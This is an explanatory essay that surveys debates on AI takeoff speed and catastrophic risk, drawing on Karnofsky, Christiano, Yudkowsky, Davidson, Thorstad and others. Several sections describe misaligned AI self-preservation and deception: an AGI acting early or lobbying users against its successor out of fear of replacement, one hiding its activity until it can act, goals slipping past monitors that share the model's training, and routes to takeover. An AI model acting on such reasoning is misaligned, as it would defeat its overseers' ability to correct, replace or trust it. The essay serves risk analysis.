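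Several commenters disagreed. One objected that a perfectly coordinated population equal to all of humanity is "literally a superintelligence". This is partly a dispute about definitions, since a large enough team of AGIs might meet the usual threshold for ASI. But calling the team an ASI would not make it safer, and its developer could have created it just by buying more chips. The same commenter said that the first human-level AI might run fifty times slower than a person, but GPT-5's running costs make that look unlikely.

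Another commenter pointed out that many ambitious and methodical people have tried to wipe out some group of humans, and very few have succeeded. The reply was that the few successes are more worrying than the failures are reassuring. A third commenter suggested that early AGIs might lack the human drive to gain power through long-term plans, because evolution selected for that drive and AI training may not.

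Copies of one model may also pursue different goals. *Weak AGIs Kill Us First*, another forum essay, distinguishes local from global purposefulness. A system is locally purposeful if it works towards whatever goal a user gives it in one session. It is globally purposeful if all its copies work towards a shared goal, whatever their users ask for. Two copies of a locally purposeful model would oppose each other if one were asked to attack a network and the other to defend it. Developers could then use some copies to guard against others. The essay predicts that global purposefulness will become more likely as developers give AIs shared memory, train them on longer tasks and let copies delegate work to one another.

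A related objection is that copies share weaknesses, so a trick that disables one copy will probably work on all of them. But shared weaknesses also make the copies harder to police, because a fault in training appears in every copy, and the copies that developers use as guards may have it too. Using a different company's model as the guard would be safer.

Karnofsky doubts that rival companies' AIs would keep each other in check. He replies that the important comparison is between the total number and resources of AIs and those of humans. That would be true if AIs from different companies had more in common with each other than with the people they worked for, which he also assumes. This assumption is probably the weakest part of his argument, because two misaligned AIs could have entirely different goals, and either might do better by exposing the other.

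### Hardware and the off switch

The copies would need chips and electricity, and other people own both. According to Epoch AI, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The equipment is also hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that the chips OpenAI used then drew about 1.9 gigawatts, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes.

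A population as large as Karnofsky's would need a large share of the world's AI chips. If 320 million copies each produced eight tokens a second, they would produce about 2.6 billion tokens a second in total. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the AI chips in existence at the end of 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second, using a model similar to the Chinese system Kimi K2.6. On those figures, the population would need at least an eighth of that capacity and possibly more than all of it. It could not use that much secretly, although the share it needs would shrink as global capacity grows, and that capacity is more than tripling each year.

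Karnofsky replies that people would willingly run the AIs on their hardware, so the AIs would not need to take it. Using AI is profitable, so he expects companies to create huge numbers of AIs and place them throughout the economy, perhaps in control of robots and weapons. He grants that being able to switch off servers would make an AI takeover harder, but he thinks a large population of AIs would find a way to protect itself. He also expects warning signs but doubts that people would act on them in time. In civil wars and revolutions, people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together.

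The off switch works best when one company runs all the copies on its own servers and can do without them for a week. It works much less well once hospitals, banks and armies depend on the same systems. One company's decision would also not be enough, because a great deal of computing power lies outside the leading laboratories, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out. A slow rise gives people more time to discover that an AI is misaligned, but it also gives them more time to become dependent on it, which makes it harder to switch off.

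### Acting early for fear of a successor

*Weak AGIs Kill Us First* gives a reason why an AGI, unlike Bostrom's treacherous AI, might not wait until it is strong enough to win. Developers regularly replace their models, and an AGI that does not know how to give its successor the same goals faces as much danger from that successor as people do. Once a more powerful system with different goals exists, the older one may never achieve its own.

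Suppose a misaligned AGI has a 2% chance of success if it acts today. If it could wait two years, it would have a 50% chance, but there is a 98% chance that it will be replaced before then. Waiting therefore gives it a 1% chance overall, so acting today is the better choice even though the attempt will almost certainly fail. The essay predicts such desperate attempts. In its mildest example, an AI urges all its users to ask their politicians to stop the release of the next version. The essay says we should treat that as a fire alarm, because it would mean the current AI fears the future one.

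One commenter doubted that an AGI would resist further progress just because it was unsure that its goals would survive. An assistant that cares only about its current task might help build its successor without considering whether its goals would survive. This seems right for systems with no lasting goals, but such systems would also have little reason to seize power. The argument that an AGI would resist progress applies only to AGIs that have long-term goals and can foresee their own replacement.

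For those AGIs, the conclusion is less alarming than the essay's title. An AI that acts too early will usually fail, and people will learn from its failure that the danger is real. The exception is an attempt that fails to give the AI control but still does enormous damage. One such case in the essay is an AI able to bribe people into starting a nuclear war, which would not require anything close to superintelligence.

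### Passing goals to the next system

An AGI that did know how to pass on its goals would instead want its developers to build a more capable successor as soon as possible, and it might be helping them do so as part of its ordinary work. This is the danger behind Ord's warning that one unaligned AI could corrupt every system after it.

The AGI would need to be about as good at AI research as the people it worked with, but it wouldn't need to be superintelligent. The process could also be slow, since a goal passed on ten times would reach the same system whether the handoffs were a week or a year apart. If the last system was an ASI, it would be misaligned. The catastrophe would then still involve ASI, as in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument, but the decisive failure would have happened years earlier in a system near human level.

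One objection is that each new generation gives developers another chance to find a hidden goal. If they had a 30% chance of finding it each time, the goal would have about a 17% chance of surviving five generations and about a 3% chance of surviving ten. A slower rise would also leave time for better checks on each system.

That calculation treats the checks as independent, but they probably would not be. A test that misses a hidden goal in one system is likely to miss the same goal in the next. Developers may also use AIs to do much of the checking, and if those AIs are copies of the model that passed the goal on, ten checks may catch little more than one would. Older models and models from other companies would make better checkers.

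Human researchers have no reliable way to give an AI the goals they want, and *Weak AGIs Kill Us First* argues that an AGI would also need to solve at least some form of this problem. Alignment research could therefore help a misaligned AGI too, and the essay recommends keeping such research out of training data once it could do so.

### People who command AI labour

AI near human level could also help a small group of people take power. Rulers have always depended on many soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey. If AIs could do those jobs, a government could ignore a general strike or order an attack that human soldiers would refuse to carry out. The AIs would only need to be competent and obedient, so they might not be misaligned, at least from the point of view of the people giving the orders.

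The hardware objection is weaker here, since the people seizing power might own the chips or be able to commandeer them. OpenAI's *The Participation Economy*, a paper addressed to G20 ministers, describes a milder version of the problem. It warns that AI could "deepen and compound incumbents' advantages" if only the largest institutions can afford the most capable agents.

A company with a large economic advantage is still far from controlling a country. Its competitors have capable AIs too, and the state has courts and an army. Without a rapid rise, a company is unlikely to get far enough ahead to overcome all of them. A government that already controls the army is a more serious worry, because it may have no domestic rival of similar strength. It could use AI to make itself much harder to remove, even if other countries had equally good AI.

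### Gradual disempowerment

People might also lose control without anyone trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need humans to function. About 60% of US national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies therefore need people as workers and customers, and governments need them as taxpayers.

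AI could remove that need one step at a time:

1. Companies that hand work and decisions to AI outcompete those that keep people in charge.
2. People earn less from work, so their spending has less influence on what companies produce.
3. Governments come to rely on taxes from AI profits and have less reason to listen to citizens.
4. Companies use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which makes it harder to reverse the earlier steps.

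Each decision could make sense to whoever makes it. A firm that refused to take the first step might go bankrupt, and people would have less reason to spend years learning a profession that AI seemed likely to take over.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In the milder one, people live comfortably on investments or government payments but no longer have much say in how the economy develops. In the worse one, AI businesses bid up the price of land and energy until people can no longer afford necessities, even though the economy is richer than ever. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

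Gradual loss of control needs no sudden jump in AI capabilities, and it could happen even if every system did exactly what its owner asked. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes it as unintentional and as caused by many AIs rather than a single one. Because the scenario doesn't require misalignment, it is not a direct counterexample to the dependence claim, which is about misaligned AGI. But it undermines the wider conclusion that people often draw from that claim, that AI poses no great threat without a rapid rise. Misalignment would make the scenario worse, because the systems that gained money and authority would have aims of their own.

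The main objection is that people would fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only the feedback that makes the problem worse. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened, just as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. Workers who expected AI to replace them might organise long before it could, and governments might restrict it in response. Jedlička argues that a society's slide into catastrophe would very probably meet serious opposition.

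Kulveit and colleagues expect some opposition but doubt that it would be enough. They think strikes and protests work in large part because society needs human labour, so people would lose their power to resist as AI replaced them. A strike next year could stop most industries, but one held after AI had taken over most jobs might stop very little. If people lost this power gradually, there would be no obvious moment to call a strike. Early resistance might also not be peaceful. Jedlička suggests that people could start conflicts because they expect advanced AI, possibly before it arrives, and that these could be among the most serious disruptions of the whole period.

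## The view that the rise will be continuous but fast by historical standards

Some researchers expect AI to improve without a sudden jump but still transform the world within a few years. They think people will use a long series of increasingly capable systems before anyone builds an ASI, and that the economy will already be growing unusually fast by then. If they are right, society would get more warning than Yudkowsky expects, but perhaps not much time to act on it.

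### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about sudden and gradual progress in blog posts in late 2008 and in person in 2011. In the collected version, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Yudkowsky imagined a small team that finds a few deep insights and builds an AI able to reprogram itself. He called this "a brain in a box in a basement". The AI might then take over badly defended computers on the internet. Even if ten thousand times the computing power made it only ten times faster at improving itself, every later improvement would run on all the new machines. Yudkowsky thought such a loop would either die out or explode, because steady growth would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

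Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the results to itself, and plans to emerge able to dominate most industries. He asked why anyone who wouldn't believe a company could do this should believe an AI could. The closest real case he knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to dominating any industry. Hanson thought this was because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

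Hanson also looked at who had gained from earlier jumps in growth. Early humans displaced their rivals almost entirely. When farming spread, the first farmers took about half the territory, and neighbours who copied them kept the rest. Edinburgh gained from its head start in the Industrial Revolution, but it needed the rest of the European economy. He thought the leaders' advantage had shrunk because ideas had become easier to copy. He gave Yudkowsky's scenario a small chance and was glad someone was working on it.

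*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later forum post that scored the two men's predictions, put Hanson slightly ahead. Yudkowsky had suspected that a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996, could run a mind roughly as capable as a human's, whereas AI has since needed enormous computing power. But Hanson had admired Cyc, a project whose staff typed in common-sense knowledge by hand, and one commenter argued that if Hanson's view were right, deep learning shouldn't have worked at all. Neither man foresaw how AI would be built, so their record is weak evidence about how the rise will end.

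### Christiano's test

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave the gradual view its best-known form in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, roughly six times today's rate. AI Impacts, a research group, quotes this test alongside Bostrom's categories, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries. A takeoff that Christiano calls slow could easily be too fast to fit Bostrom's slow category. Davidson dislikes the term "slow takeoff" for the same reason, according to the blog post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*.

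A comment under the forum post *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, apparently by Christiano, illustrates the difference between slow and fast takeoffs. Suppose that AIs can do any work people do, so that their output adds to human output, and that AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI goes from producing as much as people do to producing three times as much. Over the previous four years, AI output had grown from almost nothing to match human output, which had also grown a little, so total output had already doubled and the takeoff is slow. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling would start when AI produced an eighth as much as people. The economy would have grown by about a quarter in the previous four years, so the takeoff would be fast.

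Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought someone would build a slightly worse AI before anyone built an extremely powerful one, since the worse one is easier to build. He argued that this earlier AI would have almost as large an effect on the world. He thought the history of technology supported this, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

Investors also have a reason to fund AIs that would fill any gap in capability. If a company could raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, someone could have profited six months earlier by spending half as much on an AI that could merely transform the economy. Christiano applied the same reasoning to self-improvement, arguing that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it.

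The obvious counterexample to a continuous rise is the human species, since chimpanzees have similar brains but no technology. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas AI developers try to make every system useful, so they are less likely to jump from something like a chimpanzee to something like a human.

### Yudkowsky's replies

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky goes through the essay section by section. He accepts that every powerful system will have a slightly weaker predecessor, but not that the predecessor will have nearly as much effect. No cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas launched a year earlier and got a tenth of its business. A nuclear pile in which each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones behaves very differently from one in which it leads to 1.001. An AI's behaviour could also change suddenly while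 its abilities grew smoothly, because it would wait as long as it could hide only 95% of what it was doing and act once it could hide everything.

He also thinks world output is the wrong thing to measure. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if regulators and manufacturers still take months. So he expected the economy to grow at about its usual rate until an AI could act without anyone's permission and killed everyone.

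This is a good objection to the test. An AI could gain irreversible power before its effects showed up in economic statistics, and slow adoption could hide years of rapid progress. But Yudkowsky chose his examples because they involve jumps, so they show only that jumps are possible.

Progress so far looks more like Christiano's picture. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that in 2023 the best systems could complete only AI research tasks that take seconds, and that they can now complete some that take experts hours or days. Systems well short of AGI already write most of the code at the companies that build them. But this is evidence about progress before AGI, and the steps after AGI could be much larger.

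### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson tried to quantify a continuous takeoff in his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. He measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that companies could profitably automate the tasks within a year if they made it a priority. He estimates that AI at the 20% point could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy.

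The model treats progress as growth in "effective compute", which is the product of three quantities:

effective compute = quality of algorithms × computing power per dollar × dollars spent on the largest training run

Davidson's best guess was that getting from the first point to the second would take 10,000 times as much effective compute, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. He started with a simple calculation in which human investment alone roughly triples effective compute each year, so crossing the gap takes eight years. He then added complications one at a time.

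| What the estimate includes | Time from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Human investment only, simple calculation | 8 years |
| Human investment only, with more of the likely bottlenecks | 12 years |
| The same, with AI doing a growing share of research and other work | 5 years |
| The median when the inputs vary across their plausible ranges | 3 years |

The biggest change comes from letting AI help with the work. That help begins long before AGI, so the model has no single moment at which self-improvement starts. The results range widely, with a 10% chance of less than about ten months and a 10% chance of more than twelve years.

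Davidson's three years end at AGI, which is where Bostrom's takeoff begins. Davidson's best guess was that the step from AGI to ASI would take less than a year, because AGI would multiply the effort going into better algorithms more than tenfold. He therefore expected a fast takeoff if takeoff is measured from AGI, as it usually is in this debate.

Davidson also thought that by the time AI could replace all human cognitive work, it could very likely disempower humanity permanently if it wanted to. Like Karnofsky, he was thinking of AI in very large numbers. So he rejected the dependence claim, although his model does not cover danger.

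Davidson assumes that progress will be continuous, so the model cannot show that it will be. He also assumes that enough computing power could have produced AGI with the methods of 2020, and he leaves out shortages of data and delays in deployment. His median date for AGI was 2043, which now looks late. In the model, AGI tends to arrive more suddenly if it is easier to build, so an earlier date would be some reason to expect a takeoff shorter than three years.

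### A gradual start with a fast finish

Christiano has also moved towards a faster rise. In the comment on his test, he raised his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%. He went further in September 2026. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) says he has long believed in a relatively gradual takeoff but now sees a meaningful risk of losing control of AI very soon.

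Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, says that AI research could be fully automated in several months to several years. The six months after that could bring more progress in algorithms than the almost ten years since the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He believes the result would be superintelligence. He puts the overall risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and stresses that these are subjective estimates.

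This doesn't contradict his 2018 essay, which was mainly about what happens before superintelligence, but it weakens the reassurance that people took from it. AI could improve steadily for years and then go from AGI to ASI in months. Yudkowsky and Christiano would still disagree about how much AI will have changed the world by then and how much warning people will have had.

### More warnings and more reliance

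One clear advantage of a continuous rise is that AI systems will fail in public while they are still too weak to do irreparable damage. Bostrom's patient, deceptive AI has to avoid every mistake until it can win. If thousands of organisations are using slightly weaker systems, some of those systems will probably act too early and get caught.

Yudkowsky doubts that this would help much. He predicts that an early AI will learn to avoid whatever its operators object to, and that most operators will be pleased with it. If they recognise the danger and stop, he expects somebody else to carry on. He points out that everyone noticed the Covid pandemic, but it didn't lead governments to build many more vaccine factories. A warning is useful only if developers can find the cause of the fault and have enough time and incentive to fix it.

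Meanwhile, people come to depend on the systems that are giving the warnings. Chan and colleagues point out that as AI takes over research, the researchers lose the opportunity to notice faults and the expertise to fix them. A company that finds a serious problem in its first AI researcher can go back to using people. After several years of relying on AI, it may have few people left who understand the code, and may need the model to investigate itself.

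### How speed changes the risk

Ord lists several reasons why recursive self-improvement could be extremely dangerous. All of them concern the speed of progress, except the possibility that one unaligned AI corrupts all its successors. Chan and colleagues provide a pace for testing the reasons about speed. On one set of estimates, which ignores several possible bottlenecks, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. A year of progress at today's rate would then take about five weeks.

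Finding and correcting an error takes time. Suppose developers need four months to trace a dangerous behavior to its cause and retrain the model. If AI were advancing ten times as fast as it does today, those four months would bring more than three years' worth of progress at today's pace, and the correction might no longer work on the newest system.

Safety research could also fall behind. If AI made safety and capability research both ten times faster, developers would know as much about safety at each level of capability as they would have without the speedup. But Ord expects speed to favour the processes that create risk over those that reduce it, such as deliberation inside companies and society's efforts to understand what is happening. If capability research went ten times faster and safety research only four times faster, developers would reach each level of capability with only 40%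 of the safety research they would otherwise have done.

The size of this effect depends on the field. Chan and colleagues think attack and defence in cybersecurity might both move at the speed of AI. In biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time.

Another of Ord's reasons is that larger jumps between models would leave society no chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful ones do. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that training efficiency, meaning how much capability a given amount of computing power buys, doubles about every four and a half months. At that pace, a company that releases a model every six months would improve its efficiency about 2.5-fold between releases. At ten times that pace, the improvement would be about 10,000-fold. The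 company could release models more often to keep the steps small, but then it would have only days or weeks to learn from each one.

Finally, faster progress widens the gap between the leader and its rivals. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that openly available models were four months behind the best closed ones. At today's pace, a four-month lead equals slightly less than one doubling of efficiency. At ten times that pace, it would equal almost nine doublings, or a factor of about 470. This is Bostrom's argument about decisive leads, and it works even if progress is perfectly smooth.

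Leaks of the kind Hanson describes would limit a four-month lead, since a rival that can copy the leader's methods doesn't stay that far behind. Chan and colleagues agree that the spread of technology could help preserve checks on power. They also warn that a country expecting to fall hopelessly behind might threaten or attack the leader first.

### Whether a slow rise could do more harm

One argument for a faster rise is that the longer AI stays near human level, the more chances there are for something to go wrong. AI at that level could help terrorists make weapons, and competition could push companies to release systems they haven't tested properly. A slow rise also leaves more time for people to lose control gradually, without any AI seizing it.

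Suppose that misuse has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in each year before ASI, and that a fast rise brings a 30% chance of disaster from misaligned ASI. Over a ten-year rise, the chance of a misuse catastrophe adds up to nearly 10%, compared with 1% for a one-year rise. If the slower rise reduces the risk from misaligned ASI only to 25%, the total risk goes up slightly, from about 31% to 32%. If the slower rise reduces that risk to 10%, the total falls to about 19%. So the case for a fast rise is strongest if people would waste the extra time.

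The calculation also understates the risk of a fast rise, because it assumes that misuse stops being a problem once ASI exists. That would be true only if someone used ASI to prevent misuse. Otherwise, a fast rise would give people more dangerous tools before they had built any defences. In a slow rise, the annual risk could fall as governments stockpiled medical supplies and companies repaired their software.

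Competition is harder to judge because a slower rise lets more companies and countries catch up. That makes it less likely that one of them will dominate the rest, but it gives more of them the chance to make a fatal mistake. On balance, the argument from misuse supports using extra time well more than it supports hurrying. Delay has other drawbacks, including later medical cures, and Chan and colleagues say governments should weigh them.

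### Proposals to limit speed

Chan and colleagues published their paper on 28 September 2026 as a warning to governments. Its 22 authors include Davidson and, as Olson (2026) notes in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, one of Anthropic's founders, and the top scientists at OpenAI and Microsoft. They think an intelligence explosion is uncertain but could happen soon, and they argue that governments must prepare in advance because progress would outpace normal policymaking once the explosion began.

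Some people inside the companies were already calling for restraint. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges 'Extreme Caution' With Pace of AI* (2026) reported earlier that month that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki expected laboratories to slow down voluntarily. A company that slows down alone risks losing its lead, which is one reason to look for rules that apply to everyone.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could limit how much AI capabilities may increase within a given period, or let automated research continue only if the developer has adequate safety measures. Governments could also prepare ways to pause particular research jobs in data centres. Ord lists similar possible restrictions, including limits on the increase in capability per month, compulsory pauses when AI reaches certain levels, and bans on some approaches to self-improvement.

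A speed limit would deal most directly with large jumps and growing leads, but it would require a way to measure the speed of progress. Chan and colleagues admit that it is unclear how to combine gains in efficiency and ability into a single measure. They ask first for better reporting, because the relevant data are inside the companies. The limit would have to cover internal systems as well as released ones, since an AI can help build its successor before the public knows about either.

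A pause at a threshold is simpler because it needs only a test for whether AI has crossed it. Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs that should make governments rethink plans that assume AGI is far off. One is AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and the other is AI that has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Governments could also use this kind of test to trigger a pause. For comparison, Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reported in September that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development.

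Any of these rules would need ways to check that rival companies and countries were complying. They would also give governments a power they could abuse, for instance by slowing every company except a favoured one.

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. A narrower law could ban only recursive self-improvement, but its effect would depend heavily on how it defined the term. Ord's broad definition would make it illegal for an AI company to use its own coding assistant. Under Anthropic's narrow definition, a company might be able to avoid the ban by keeping a few people to approve what the AI had already decided.

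## The view that no rapid rise is coming and that near-human AI can be contained

Some sceptics think governments will never need to limit how fast AI improves itself, because self-improvement will slow down on its own. Others think people can contain AI at roughly human level by controlling what it can reach and do. If both groups are right, the danger is small. But a slowdown isn't enough without containment, because AI that never becomes superintelligent could still do catastrophic harm.

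### Thorstad's objections to an explosion

Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) is the most detailed philosophical case against an intelligence explosion. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level. He doubts that its intelligence would then keep accelerating until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours. Even exponential growth may be too slow for that. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and twenty years if intelligence doubles every two years. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

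Thorstad thinks a claim this strong needs very strong evidence, and that until someone provides it we should consider an intelligence explosion unlikely. Rapid growth often levels off. A 1960 model predicted that world population would become infinite by 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

This puts the burden of proof on anyone who predicts near-infinite growth, but warnings about AI rarely depend on growth that extreme. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply that Davidson co-wrote, separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and finds the weak version much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly argues that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly change AI's abilities in a short time, in ways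 that matter for safety. An AI that went from human level to ASI in three years and then stopped improving would still be an ASI, even though its growth would fall short of a singularity.

Thorstad also expects ideas for improving AI to become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research, after inflation. By the 2000s, the number had fallen below one. He argues that AI researchers would face the same problem, because the remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who is looking. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) cites a related idea from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, the "complexity brake", which is that the problems a system has to solve to become more intelligent may get harder faster than the system improves.

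Thorstad's main example, the computer chip, also supports the case for a rapid rise. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort behind each doubling of chip capacity rose eighteenfold. But capacity still doubled about every two years, growing around three-million-fold, because the industry spent far more on research. An AI workforce could grow much faster than a human one, though whether it would grow faster than the difficulty of the research is an empirical question.

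Extra copies of an AI may also add less than extra people. A commenter on *Rebooting the Singularity* objected that running two AI systems in parallel is not like hiring two researchers, because people bring different ideas and training while the copies are identical. Davidson's co-author replied by imagining a machine that duplicates Ava, a talented engineer at a leading laboratory. Each new hire will on average be a little worse than the last, while every copy of Ava is as good as she is and can learn new things. The commenter accepted this for the first few copies but thought a company made up only of Avas would share all her blind spots. That seems right, so developers would probably gain less from each extra copy unless they could make the copies think differently.

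Bottlenecks are probably Thorstad's best objection. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of a process but not the remaining tenth, the whole process can never go more than ten times faster. Mines, power stations and chip factories take time to build, and a single slow step can hold up the rest. Even if no new factories were needed, a shortage of chips for experiments might hold up progress. But a tenfold limit would not be very reassuring, because at that pace a lead of a few months would be very large.

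Physical limits are more certain but less informative. Thorstad infers that growth in AI will eventually slow, because the best transistors are only about ten atoms across and circuits overheat if too much power goes through them. That is surely true, but growth might slow only when AI is far beyond the human level. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI's chips draw could power 95 million brains. Physics therefore leaves a lot of room for more efficient AI, though engineers may not find out how to build it.

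Thorstad's remaining objection is that better hardware brings only modest gains in intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but it would be odd to say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. According to a 2018 post for Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, it is very plausible that designing machines has diminishing returns like those in chess.

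These comparisons depend on the scale. In chess ratings, a lead of 400 points gives the stronger player odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 400 points every decade seems to improve at a steady pace, but each gain multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by ten. Thorstad challenged his opponents to find a measure of ability that rises exponentially, and the length of the tasks AI can complete is now a good candidate. In AI research, that length rose from seconds in 2023 to hours or days in 2026. It is closer to what matters for self-improvement than a count of transistors, though it isn't a measure of intelligence either.

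Thorstad is most persuasive when he criticizes his opponents' evidence. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer.

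Bostrom got infinite growth by assuming that AI becomes easier to improve as it becomes more intelligent. He based this on the idea that computing capacity had been doubling every 18 months with roughly constant effort, but the effort had grown enormously. If improvement gets harder instead, his own equation gives growth slower than exponential. Thorstad shows that the leading philosophical defenders of an intelligence explosion had not established that it was likely, though he doesn't claim that it is impossible.

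### Naam and Salvaggio on self-improvement in 2026

By 2026, sceptics had to explain why AI could help to build AI without setting off an intelligence explosion. The futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that this feedback loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. In Yudkowsky's comparison with a reactor, that suggests a *k* of between 0.1 and 0.2. Ten months of progress would then lead to one or two extra months, those would lead to three to twelve extra days, and all later rounds together would add very little.

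Naam argues that impressive-looking gains in AI bring sharply diminishing returns, that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, and that laboratories need exponentially more resources to keep up the current pace. They may need better AI to avoid slowing down. He still expects progress to be extremely fast by the standards of almost any other technology, and he admits he could be wrong. Lambert (2026) had already argued in March, in *Lossy self-improvement*, that self-improvement is real but doesn't lead to a fast takeoff.

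Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that about six weeks later METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. This undermines one of Naam's premises more than his conclusion. By the same simple arithmetic, a doubling due entirely to AI would imply a *k* of about 0.5, which is well above his range but still too low for the loop to sustain itself.

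In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" refers to. If it means the model alone, the model has to come up with new ideas and judge which changes are improvements. He points out that many recent gains come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, especially in coding and mathematics. These gains don't show that the systems are getting better at deciding what to work on. Copies with the same training also tend to converge on the same ideas, which Salvaggio compares to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker until there is only noise.

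He cites an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished conference papers and asked the people who wrote the papers to grade the results. The agents managed the engineering but otherwise failed badly. They mostly ignored feedback and persisted with plainly hopeless approaches.

The experiment shows what those agents did when people left them to work alone. It doesn't show that AI can't lead research, since by September 2026 Claude was reportedly leading about a quarter of Anthropic's model research and development. An AGI would also, by definition, be able to do the parts these agents failed at. The result is therefore better evidence that AGI hasn't arrived than that AGI would change little.

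Wen's survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) likewise finds that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing more of them. It does not find that they can reliably accelerate their own improvement, and it lists the quality of feedback among the main constraints.

The feedback problem is smaller if the "self" is a whole company, because staff can suggest new directions and experiments show whether an idea works. But people are then part of the loop and can interrupt it, so Salvaggio's question supports the case for containment, at least until companies automate those people's jobs.

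### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the fullest case for containment. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, while remaining a tool people control. They reject a fast takeoff, but say their argument about AI's effects would hold even if progress in AI methods became arbitrarily fast.

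Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we should worry about power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, more than intelligence. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but vastly more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. AI adds to those tools, so Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people who use AI, not with people working unaided. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they want to stop AI from gaining power. Researchers who worry about superintelligence mostly assume that a capable enough AI will gain power, and try to make sure it uses that power well.

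An AI that writes excellent contracts has little power if it can't sign them, send email or spend money. But some abilities can let an AI gain power it wasn't given. An AI that is very good at hacking can give itself access, and one that is very good at persuasion can talk someone into granting it.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting events such as elections. They think people are already close to the limit in such tasks, unlike in chess, where a human partner can add almost nothing to a good program. Their case depends heavily on these predictions, because if AI became much better than people at persuasion, as it is at chess, it might be able to gain power through a chat window alone.

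### Slow adoption

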